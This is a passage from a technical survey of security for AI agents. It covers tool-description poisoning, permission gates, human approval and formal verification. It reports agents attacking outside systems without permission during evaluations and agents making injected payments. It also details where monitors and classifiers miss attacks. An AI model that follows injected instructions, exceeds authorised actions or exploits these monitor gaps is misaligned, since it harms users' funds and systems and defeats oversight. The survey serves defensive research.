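Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, measured how a tool's description affects whether a model selects it when the code stays the same. They had a language model write several descriptions for the same server, each stressing a different quality, and gave every tool a random identifier so that its name could not affect the choice. They tested ten types of server with 100 requests each, using gpt-4o-mini. The model selected a tool 17.8% of the time when its description made clear what the tool did and when to use it, and 6.2% of the time when it did not. When several equivalent servers competed, one whose description met all the study's criteria won 72% of selections, against a baseline of 20%. A unit test could not have distinguished the versions, since they ran identical code.

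The study used one small model from 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Faghih, Wang and colleagues also found, in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, that editing a tool's description could drastically increase its use relative to competing tools. Server developers therefore have a reason to write descriptions that make models more likely to choose their tool, whether or not it is the best one for the job.

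More complete tool descriptions don't always improve an agent's performance. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite descriptions to add missing parts, such as limitations and guidance on use, and then ran agents on a benchmark of MCP tasks. Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but agents took 67% more steps, and performance fell in about one case in six.

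### Defects in published descriptions

Wang and colleagues also collected 10,831 MCP servers and had gpt-4o-mini compare each tool's description with its code and list the mismatches and omissions. They found 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 in which it didn't describe the return value, 931 in which it left out some behaviour, and 572 in which it described behaviour that did not exist. Only 203 cases had a wrong parameter type, which makes sense because software can generate and check types, whereas a person has to remember to update a description. The counts are approximate because a small model did the labelling.

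The most common defect (7,894 cases) was a tool name that other servers also used, such as `read_file`. This causes trouble only if one agent connects to two servers that use the same name.

Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one weakness in 97.1% of the descriptions. In 56%, the tool's purpose was unclear. Because nearly every tool fails this standard, it is not much help in finding the dangerous ones, but some of the weaknesses cause real problems. In their example, the description of a tool for historical share prices mentioned a start and an end without naming those arguments or giving a date format, so the model defaulted to a broad period and fetched years of data for questions about a single month. Every call was valid, but the agent became slow and expensive. Naming the arguments and giving a date format solved the problem.

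### The instruction stack of a coding agent

A coding agent combines prose from several authors. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, recorded what Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode send to their models. They ran 1,886 releases, each in a fresh sandbox with an empty project folder and the same short task, and intercepted the first request to the main model. They call everything the agent adds to the user's text the instruction stack. In everyday use, a request can contain these layers:

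| Layer | Usual author |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's maker |
| Tool definitions | The agent's maker, or the developers of any MCP servers the user has connected |
| Lists of available skills and sub-agents | The agent's maker, or whoever installed them |
| Facts such as the date and working folder | The harness, at run time |
| Project instruction files | The project's developers |
| The task | The user |

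The test task was only 21 characters long, and the user's text made up less than 0.1% of each agent's latest request. Tool definitions took up 77% of the request in Claude Code, 72% in Qwen Code, 63% in OpenCode, 41% in Codex and 19% in Gemini CLI. Claude Code's system prompt accounted for 13%. The description of its Workflow tool was about twice as long as the system prompt and included a rule that the model should use the tool only when the user explicitly asks for several agents to work together. A reviewer who read only the system prompt would miss this rule.

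The labels in a request don't reliably show who wrote each message. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages labelled as the user's. They also sometimes insert the reply "Got it. Thanks for the context!" under the model's label, although the model didn't write it.

The layers can also contradict one another. In 186 of the 493 captured releases of Claude Code, an instruction forbade the model to add any code comments unless asked. From release 2.1.154, the instruction was to match the density of existing comments. If a project's instruction file required a comment on every function, the model under the older rule had to judge whether the file counted as a request, and no code settled the question. Paixão and colleagues did not measure how often such conflicts occur. They cite Mason's *Arbiter* (2026), which analyzes conflicting instructions within the makers' own prompts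 for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

### How developers change prompts

Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 Python repositories. Only 204 of the 931 commits (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change, and 142 of those had only a general note such as "Update prompts". The researchers used a model to flag changes that might make a prompt inconsistent, then read the 205 it flagged and confirmed that 15 did. In one, a developer had reduced the chunk size for writing code from 400 lines to 150, but left a later request for "the next 400 lines". The researchers did not review the changes the model passed, so the true number may be higher.

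The researchers also tried to find out whether the changes worked. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only 7 had test cases or example inputs that they could run. The model's output changed as intended in four projects, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. The other 94 had nothing the researchers could run, which shows how seldom outsiders can check a prompt change.

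Developers of coding agents seem to document more, but they often leave out the reason for the wording. Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the four open-source agents to 496 pull requests and separate commits. In 48% of them, the developers explained why the text sent to the model had changed. In another 42%, they explained only the accompanying code change. Developers gave some reason in 24 of the pull requests and commits that altered text about permissions or risky operations, and they cited safety in two of those. Without the reason, a later maintainer can't tell whether an odd sentence prevents a real hazard or works around a fault in a model the agent no longer uses.

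### Poisoned tool descriptions

Tool-description poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's definition. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, notes that the harness loads definitions before the model chooses a tool, so a poisoned definition can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. In the accounts agent, a poisoned description on any connected server could do the same damage as a malicious invoice.

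An attacker can also wait until a tool has passed review and then replace its description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, calls this a "rug pull" and reports that current MCP clients do not alert users when a definition changes. Pinning addresses this by having the harness store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, of each description and schema it has approved, and refuse any definition that no longer matches. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so somebody has to review them. Pinning can't help if the first version was malicious, or if the server's code changes while the description stays the same. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that publishers sign each version of a definition and, optionally, include a hash of the interface to the service behind the tool. A signature establishes who published the text but not whether it is truthful, and the service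 could still change its behaviour without changing its interface.

Scanners search tool descriptions for suspicious instructions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested one on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, and it wrongly flagged nine. Six of these contained an instruction to use a related tool instead, which is normal advice in a tool description but also a way to steer a model. The study recommends using scanners only together with pinning and checks on tool results.

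A third check compares the description with the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) presents DCIChecker, which gathers the code behind a tool, identifies its sensitive operations and looks for inconsistencies with the description. The result depends on gathering the right code, and a mismatch may only mean that the documentation is outdated. The method also requires the source code. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the firm can't confirm that the server runs the published code.

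Teams can also review prompts and tool descriptions as they review code, with a second reader and a written reason for each change. A reviewer would catch the VAT error by comparing the sentence with the function. But a reviewer can't predict how a model will respond to new wording just by reading it, so a prompt change also needs repeated runs with the real model.

### Whether a prompt can be a specification

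Hasan and colleagues describe a tool description as both a requirement and a prompt. The two sentences in `pay_supplier` show why the difference matters. "The amount includes VAT" is a claim about the function that a reviewer can check against the code, whichever model the firm uses. "Use only for invoices the user has asked to pay" is an instruction to the model. It specifies what the firm wants, and a person could use it as a test oracle to judge a finished run, but it does not determine what the agent will do because its effect depends on the model.

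Ordinary programs can also behave differently under different compilers, but the standard for a language such as C identifies which behaviours may differ. Nobody has written such a document for English prompts, and the evidence suggests that it would be hard to write. Hasan and colleagues found no combination of description components that improved results across all the models and subject areas they tested. Developers have nevertheless moved wording from one agent to another. In June 2025, 87% of the text segments in OpenCode's instructions matched Claude Code's. By August 2026, at least 95% of each agent's segments appeared in none of the other four. This is consistent with developers adapting their prompts to particular models, though ordinary editing could have the same result.

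Moving a rule out of prose gives it a fixed meaning. If the system prompt contains "ask before making large payments", the model decides what counts as large. If a configuration file contains `ask_above: 5000` and the gate reads it, every payment over €5,000 waits for a person. Developers can test the limit with two calls, and a change from 5000 to 50000 is obvious in review. This advantage is lost if the harness only copies the value into the prompt. Configuration also can't express a rule that no program can evaluate, such as Q. The harness should still tell the model about the limit, so that it doesn't make plans that depend on payments the gate will hold. Compiling more complicated written rules into gates raises other problems.

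Prompts still contain many such rules, despite the shift to configuration that Barbaste and colleagues observed. Paixão and colleagues found that text about permissions and risky operations did not shrink between the first and latest captured releases of any agent. In Qwen Code, it grew by 3,400 characters.

### Portable harness specifications

If wording affects behaviour and changes between releases, a test result should identify the text that the agent ran with. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) propose a common record for this in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. It names the release and the model, and describes eight components of the harness, including its persistent instructions, tools, sandbox and permissions. Instructions and permissions have separate entries because the model may ignore an instruction. For each run, the record adds a copy or hash of the starting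 configuration, a log of important changes, and the final state. An earlier template, HarnessCard, describes a harness only once, at publication. Claude Code, the paper's worked example, does not produce the three run-level records itself.

Such a record would identify the text but not predict its effect. An auditor can use a hash only if someone has kept the original text, and can trust the log only if the agent can't write to it.

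Gertler and colleagues support their case with a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. The benchmark has 50 tasks, so the difference is about five tasks and could be chance. OpenAI found a larger difference in a safety test. After its agents compromised outside systems during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the company built a test of how often its models attack targets without permission. In preliminary experiments, the measured tendency fell by more than 100-fold in some cases when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research setup. OpenAI changed the code and the prose together, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the wording.

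## Permission policies and least privilege for tool calls

Once a rule moves from the prompt into a gate, somebody has to decide which calls the gate should allow. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One is complete mediation, and three others apply just as directly to a permission gate. Least privilege means that every program and user should hold only the permissions the job requires. Fail-safe defaults refuse any request that isn't explicitly permitted, including requests nobody thought of. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection code small enough for people to inspect.

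Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its job changes with each request. The accounts agent needs to make payments only when the user asks for them. If the firm gives it standing permission to pay any supplier, a malicious invoice can trigger a payment even when the user asked only for a summary.

### One tool call through the gate

Suppose an invoice has misled the model into requesting a payment of €1,200 to account 999, which is not on the supplier register. A typical gate works like this:

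1. The harness extracts the tool name and arguments from the model's reply and rejects the call if they don't fit the tool's schema.
2. The gate looks up the facts its rules refer to, such as the register.
3. It selects the rules for `pay_supplier` and tests their conditions against the arguments.
4. If a "forbid" rule matches, the gate refuses the call. Otherwise, a matching "allow" rule permits it and a matching "ask" rule sends it to a person. If no rule matches, the gate refuses.
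5. The harness runs the tool, returns an error to the model, or suspends the run until the person answers.

Here no rule allows the payment, so the model receives an error and can go on to the next invoice.

Some gates also search the arguments for signs of an attack. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that extracts all the text in a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and then checks the policy. It holds high-risk calls for up to five minutes while a person reviews them. The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a suite its developers had assembled. It also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries with an ordinary "or" condition. But account 999 is just a number, so no attack pattern would match it. The gate also misses calls made outside the software library it monitors, so installing it does not guarantee complete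 mediation.

### P as a Cedar policy

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Each rule permits or forbids a principal (whoever is acting) to perform an action on a resource. If the resource is the bank account that receives the money, the firm can write P like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts",
  action == Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource in Register::"suppliers"
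);
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts",
  action == Action::"read_invoice",
  resource
);
```

Cedar allows a request exactly when at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026, *AUTOCEDAR*). A payment to account 999 matches neither rule, so Cedar refuses it. It would also refuse `run_shell` or any other tool the firm adds without writing a rule for it.

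The firm can add its €5,000 limit as a forbid rule, which overrides any permit:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when { context.cents > 500000 }
unless { context.approved };
```

Cedar can return only allow or deny, so the harness has to ask the user, set `approved` from the reply and submit the request again. The harness must never take that value from the model's output. It must also supply the value with every request, because Cedar skips a rule if a missing value causes an error in its condition, and skipping this rule would allow the payment.

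Cedar policies are easier to analyse than a gate written in Python. Cedar comes with a compiler that translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. After an edit, the firm can check whether the new policy allows any request that the old one refused, and the solver returns an example if there is one.

Cedar is also stateless, as Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) point out in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. Each decision depends only on the request and the data supplied with it, so Cedar cannot enforce "pay each invoice once" unless the harness records payments and passes in that record. A gate that keeps state takes more work to verify.

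### Allowlists and privileges for one task

The simplest policy is a static allowlist, which names the tools or commands that may run without asking. Users tend to write these lists broadly. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. (The wording leaves unclear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules.)

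Narrowing the list of allowed tools for each task can reduce successful attacks, but it can also make ordinary tasks fail. A list of tool names also can't distinguish a payment to the right account from a payment to the wrong one. AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the data an agent reads, includes a defence in which a model picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that on the benchmark's banking tasks, this defence cut successful attacks from 46.5% to 11.8%, but also cut success on ordinary tasks with no attack from 79.2% to 58.3%.

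Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, therefore restrict arguments as well as tools, and write a new policy for each task:

1. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model writes a policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The gate checks every call against that policy and refuses calls that match no rule.
3. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a revised policy.
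4. An SMT solver compares the two. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the system applies the new policy *P*′ automatically when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Any other change needs approval.

An injected instruction may fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't add a permission without approval. In AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, and attack success still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. That drop reflects how well the model wrote policies, not the solver's checks. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an injected tool result could still lead to an update that relaxes the policy, and that hand-written policies are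 error-prone.

A policy derived from the request can't restrict details that the request leaves out. Yu and colleagues reran Progent on the banking tasks with a smaller open model, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Twelve of the 16 successes came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't name the account. The request "Pay the July invoices" doesn't name the accounts either.

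The firm could close the gap with what Progent calls a generic policy, a set of fixed rules for every task, but it would have to write P as a prohibition. In the published algorithm, a call that matches no generic rule passes to the task's own policy, which a model writes. If the generic rule is "allow payments to registered accounts", a payment to account 999 doesn't match it, and the task's policy may then allow the payment. The rule "forbid payments to accounts outside the register" would block it, because the task's policy can't override a generic refusal.

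### Tracking where an argument came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which restricts tool calls based on where their data came from. A model that sees only the user's request writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts values from outside text, such as the account number on an invoice. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against the developers' rules for that tool.

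An invoice can't add a payment to this program, because the model wrote the program without reading the invoice. The invoice can still supply a false account number or amount. The firm could require account numbers to come from the register, but the amount has to come from the invoice.

CaMeL is a poor fit for tasks in which outside text is supposed to determine the next step. For example, Shi and colleagues describe a request to carry out the to-do list in a coworker's email, where the planning model can't write the program without reading the list. CaMeL also requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. According to Yu and colleagues, agents in the headline configuration completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across the models tested.

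### Asking a person

Of these methods, only human approval can take Q into account, because the user knows which invoices they meant. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic put the rate at 97% in August 2026. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

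An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also used the study to support its alternative, a classifier model that blocked 89% of the same commands.

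People examine some approval requests more closely than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual actions. The accounts firm might therefore get better decisions by asking the user to approve one list of ten payments than by asking about each payment separately.

In auto mode, edits inside the project and actions decided by fixed rules skip the classifier, which reviews most other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so injected text can't influence it directly. But it also couldn't check the accounts agent's payment against the invoice, because it would never receive the invoice. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised.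 With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user.

The designs differ in who makes the rules, when they do so, and what the rules leave out:

| Design | Who writes the policy | When | What it cannot express |
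|---|---|---|---|
| Static allowlist | Users or developers | Before the run | Limits that change with the task |
| Cedar | Developers or a security team | Before deployment | Order and repetition, unless the harness supplies the history |
| Progent | A model, plus any fixed rules people add | At the start of each task, with updates | Details the request leaves out, unless a fixed rule covers them |
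| CaMeL | Developers write tool rules, and a model writes each program | Before deployment and at each request | Plans that depend on text the agent has yet to read |
| Human approval | The user | At each call | Any rule that others could check in advance |

### Compiling written rules into a gate

Many organisations already have written rules, and a model can translate them into a policy. Yu and colleagues, who work at the company Corners, measured the errors this introduces. Their compiler, NOMOS, works as follows:

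1. A program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model makes five attempts to turn each clause into rules. It picks a condition from a fixed list, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and the tools the rule should guard.
3. A program compares each candidate rule with the tools' definitions, repairs or rejects defective ones, and drops rules without a majority among the five attempts.
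4. The remaining rules go to a gate that runs without a model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent's claim that a customer has agreed counts for nothing.

They tested it on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 (36.7%) had structural defects, as did 7 of the 53 for retail (13.2%). After merging duplicates, the compiler kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

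One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no customer could have been authenticated. Other candidate rules required confirmation before harmless lookups or tested an argument that the tool didn't have. In a separate extraction without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes.

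These checks compare names and lists, so they can't determine whether a rule has the same meaning as the policy clause. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule passed every structural check, but it prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. The compiler's developers caught the error by replaying recorded runs. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones. The compiler also checks each rule separately, so two rules that pass can still block each other.

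With the checked rules in place, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of state-changing calls for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. When another model judged a sample of 160 calls, it agreed with those rules only about half the time, often because it accepted one "yes" from the customer as covering several changes. On that looser reading, the rates still fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail.

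The airline result is partly due to the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the gate and 353 without. It still completed more tasks with the gate, and the share it completed in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%. Success on retail tasks did not change significantly. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. A missing rule causes no error, so the firm would need an independent check to discover it. The compiler is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the published rules but can't repeat the compilation.

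### Translating instructions into Cedar

Mondl and colleagues translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. One model writes the policy, Cedar's tools check it for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and other models judge whether it matches the original text. They tested the policy on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had written an 88-rule safety policy for the benchmark and hand-coded 23 of the rules. The Cedar policy, which also included constraints copied from Hong's tool server, blocked 167 of 300 runs that already had the hand-coded safeguards.

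Mondl and colleagues read this as broader coverage, but it could also mean that the policy is too strict. On ordinary tasks, it blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. A policy that refused every write would have scored even higher, and the study did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have complied after a refusal, but these runs were recorded, so the agent could not respond. The researchers warn that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch protection off.

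AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, settles what the requirements mean before a model writes the policy. It breaks the requirements into small conditions, each tied to a sentence, and a person or another model approves them one at a time. It then uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse, and Cedar's solver checks the finished policy against both. In 200 ordinary access-control cases that did not involve agents, 89% of AutoCedar's policies were equivalent to a reference policy, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

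The approval step remains a weak point. In one of their examples, a band's members may download the tracks on its album. If the reviewer approves a vocabulary in which "band member" is just a role, members of any band can download the album, and no later check will detect the error. The accounts firm could make a similar mistake if "approved supplier" meant approved by any of its branches.

### The price in refused work

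AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas and compiled them. Under the main rule, the agent could send, pay or change only what the user had named. The banking policy also allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history.

| Area | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
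|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the researchers had already loosened the banking policy after seeing it block ordinary tasks. Four of the five successful travel attacks only needed the agent to recommend something in its reply, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

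The gate made the agent nearly useless in Slack because much of the ordinary work there depends on things the agent discovers. For example, a user may ask for a summary of an article that a colleague posted. The user never names the link, so the gate treats it the same as one planted by an attacker. In banking, the gate seldom gets in the way because the user or the account history usually identifies the payee, but it blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

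A deployment that can tolerate some successful attacks can use less restrictive defenses. Repeating the user's request after each tool result did not harm performance on ordinary banking tasks, but 31.9% of attacks still succeeded. The accounts firm could also have its gate require a person's approval for payments to unregistered accounts instead of refusing them. New suppliers would then get paid, but P would depend on that person, who may approve a payment without checking it after seeing many prompts that day.

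### What a correct gate leaves to the model

Zero successful attacks in the banking result means that no money reached the attacker's account. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the injected text still prompted the agent to make a payment, but to somebody already in the transaction history, which the policy permitted. In the accounts agent, such payments would satisfy P but violate Q. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring each payment to match a request for that payment, but they haven't tested such a rule. The rule would also need a way to determine which payments "the July invoices" covers.

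They then tested a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, under the same three banking rules. Again no money reached the attacker, but the agent made injected payments to known payees in 11 of 140 runs. These payments totaled \$41,250, including four of \$10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question.

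## What formal verification proves about an agent

Yu and colleagues' gate stopped the attacker from getting any money in a few hundred banking runs. Formal verification can prove this kind of result for every run with any model.

### A proof over every possible reply

Some notation makes the inductive argument for P precise. Let *s* be the state of the accounts agent: the conversation so far and the list of payments the bank has made. Let *m* be a reply from the model, and step(*s*, *m*) the state once the harness has dealt with that reply. Write I(*s*) for "every payment in *s* went to an account on the register". The proof of P has two parts:

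1. I(*s*₀) is true, where *s*₀ is the state before the first pass.
2. For every state *s* and every reply *m*, if I(*s*) is true, then I(step(*s*, *m*)) is true.

By induction, I is true after any number of passes. The proof needs no facts about the model because part 2 covers every *m*, including replies the model would never produce.

Part 1 holds because the agent has paid nobody yet. For part 2, a reply may contain several tool calls, but the harness takes them one at a time, so it is enough to consider a single call:

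- If the call is to `pay_supplier` with a registered account, the harness makes one payment, and it goes to a registered account.
- If the account is not on the register, the gate returns false and the harness pays nobody.
- If the call has no account at all, the gate raises an error and the program crashes. The user has a broken agent, but P still holds.
- If the call is to `read_invoice`, the conversation grows and the list of payments stays the same.
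- If the call names any other tool, the gate refuses it.

The argument uses these assumptions:

- Only this loop can make the bank pay. Any other program with the bank credentials is outside the proof.
- `read_invoice` does nothing but read.
- `pay_supplier` makes one payment, to the account it receives.
- `REGISTER` is a collection of whole account numbers. If a colleague loaded it as one long string, Python's `in` would accept any fragment of it, even a single digit.

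A computer can check the reasoning over the five cases, but people have to establish the assumptions by review, testing and sandboxing. The proof applies only to these lines of code, so anyone who changes the loop or the gate has to prove P again.

### Properties that a gate can enforce

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of such proofs using a 2000 paper by Schneider on enforceable security policies. A monitor that watches a single run and can block its next step can enforce only safety properties, and only when it can observe the events involved. A run that violates a safety property does so by some finite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

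| Property | What would show a violation | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment goes to an account outside the register (P) | One such payment | Yes |
| No invoice is paid twice | The second payment | Yes, if the gate keeps a record |
| Every July invoice is eventually paid | Nothing finite, since the agent might still pay on the next pass | No |
| Every July invoice is paid by 31 July | An unpaid invoice on 1 August | No, because refusing calls can't make a payment happen |
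| The agent's emails reveal nothing about the register | A comparison of runs with different registers | Not exactly, though a stricter rule can be enough |
| The agent pays the invoices the user meant (Q) | A wrong payment, which only the user can recognise | No |

Task success falls in the lower half of the table. A gate that refuses every call satisfies P perfectly and never pays a bill.

### Tether: labels that follow the data

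The proof of P needs a `pay_supplier` call with a named account, which the shell version of the accounts agent does not have. Sistla and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built Tether for agents that run arbitrary shell commands. It handles each command as follows:

1. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, so its changes don't reach the real files. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
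2. It records the system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system, and translates them into 11 abstract actions such as read, copy and upload.
3. A policy allows or denies each action. The policy is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks.
4. If the policy allows every action, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

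Every file has a confidentiality label: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order. The agent has a label too, which rises to match the most confidential data it has read. In the paper's example, an inventory file is Sensitive, a status report is Public, and the rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. Tether lets the agent upload the report. It also lets the agent copy the inventory over the report, but the report's label then becomes Sensitive. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it.

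A stateless Cedar rule would treat the two uploads alike. Dogwood, an Amazon extension of Cedar, can refer to past events, but its rules must list each possible chain of copies. With *m* kinds of copying action, a chain of *j* copies can take *m*ʲ forms. A label avoids this by keeping the relevant history with the file, however many copies the agent makes.

Sistla and colleagues proved four theorems about every policy in their language. A permissive rule cannot override a denial by another rule in the same policy. If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can bypass the second. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the labels and privileges unchanged.

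They also proved seven invariants of the 24-rule policy they used in their experiments. If *B* describes a bad state, each proof has this form:

for every finite sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, the state after running them under the policy does not satisfy *B*

The induction is the same as for the accounts agent, but with abstract actions in place of replies. One invariant is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the run starts without any. Another is that an agent that has read Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data cannot gain administrator privileges. A language model wrote the proofs, which is safe because Lean's small proof checker rejects any invalid step.

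The trusted computing base contains the operating system kernel, the tracer, the file-system layer, the proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's checker, compiler and runtime. The translation is the main concern because the theorems cover only what happens after it. Sistla and colleagues tested it by generating data flows with known answers and carrying them out in many different ways. They also had a model attack the monitor, and the attacks' success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed gaps. One gap involved hard links, which are second names for the same file, and the theorems would still hold for a version that missed them.

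### Tether's results and their scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). The agent had a harmful side task in 344 of the runs and no such task in 1,590. The researchers compared Tether with the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5. They tested the classifier with its default rules alone and with Tether's policy added.

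| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | False positives | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 2.3% | 145 of 145 (100%) | 5.0% |
| Auto mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 35.3% | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 14.7% | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 1.7% |

On LinuxArena, the classifier with the policy missed two attacks but raised about a third as many false alarms as Tether. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't called for, and 7 involved undeclared hosts. The other 17 came from commands that open secret files incidentally, such as a search of the whole disk. Tether can't determine whether the agent used the contents of those files, so it treats them as used.

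The 100% applies only to runs that Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries. They also left out attacks that break no information-flow rule, such as planting malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. By their count, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs can only be judged by examining their content, which no formal monitor can do. A stricter policy could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% respectively, but only by blocking background processes and databases or asking the user about them.

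The false-positive rates may also be underestimated. A language model drafted the policy, and the researchers refined it on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much ordinary work. They did not use information about the side tasks to set each task's labels, but the policy could still produce more false alarms on new ordinary tasks.

### VeriGuard: contracts on policy code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, verify the gate's own code instead. A language model turns a security request in plain English into a Python function, together with preconditions and postconditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, runs generated tests, and passes the function to Nagini, a verifier for Python. Nagini tries to prove a Hoare triple:

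{precondition} function {postcondition}

A successful proof shows that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the postcondition is true when it finishes. For the accounts gate, the postcondition could be "if the result is true for a payment, the account is on the register". If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model, which revises the code.

The proof doesn't establish that the function's arguments are accurate. In VeriGuard's experiments, a language model extracted them at run time from the agent's inputs and outputs. If the model read the accounts agent's conversation and reported a registered account when the tool call contained account 999, the verified function would behave as proved and still approve a payment to the wrong account. The accounts gate avoids this by taking the account directly from the call that the harness is about to execute.

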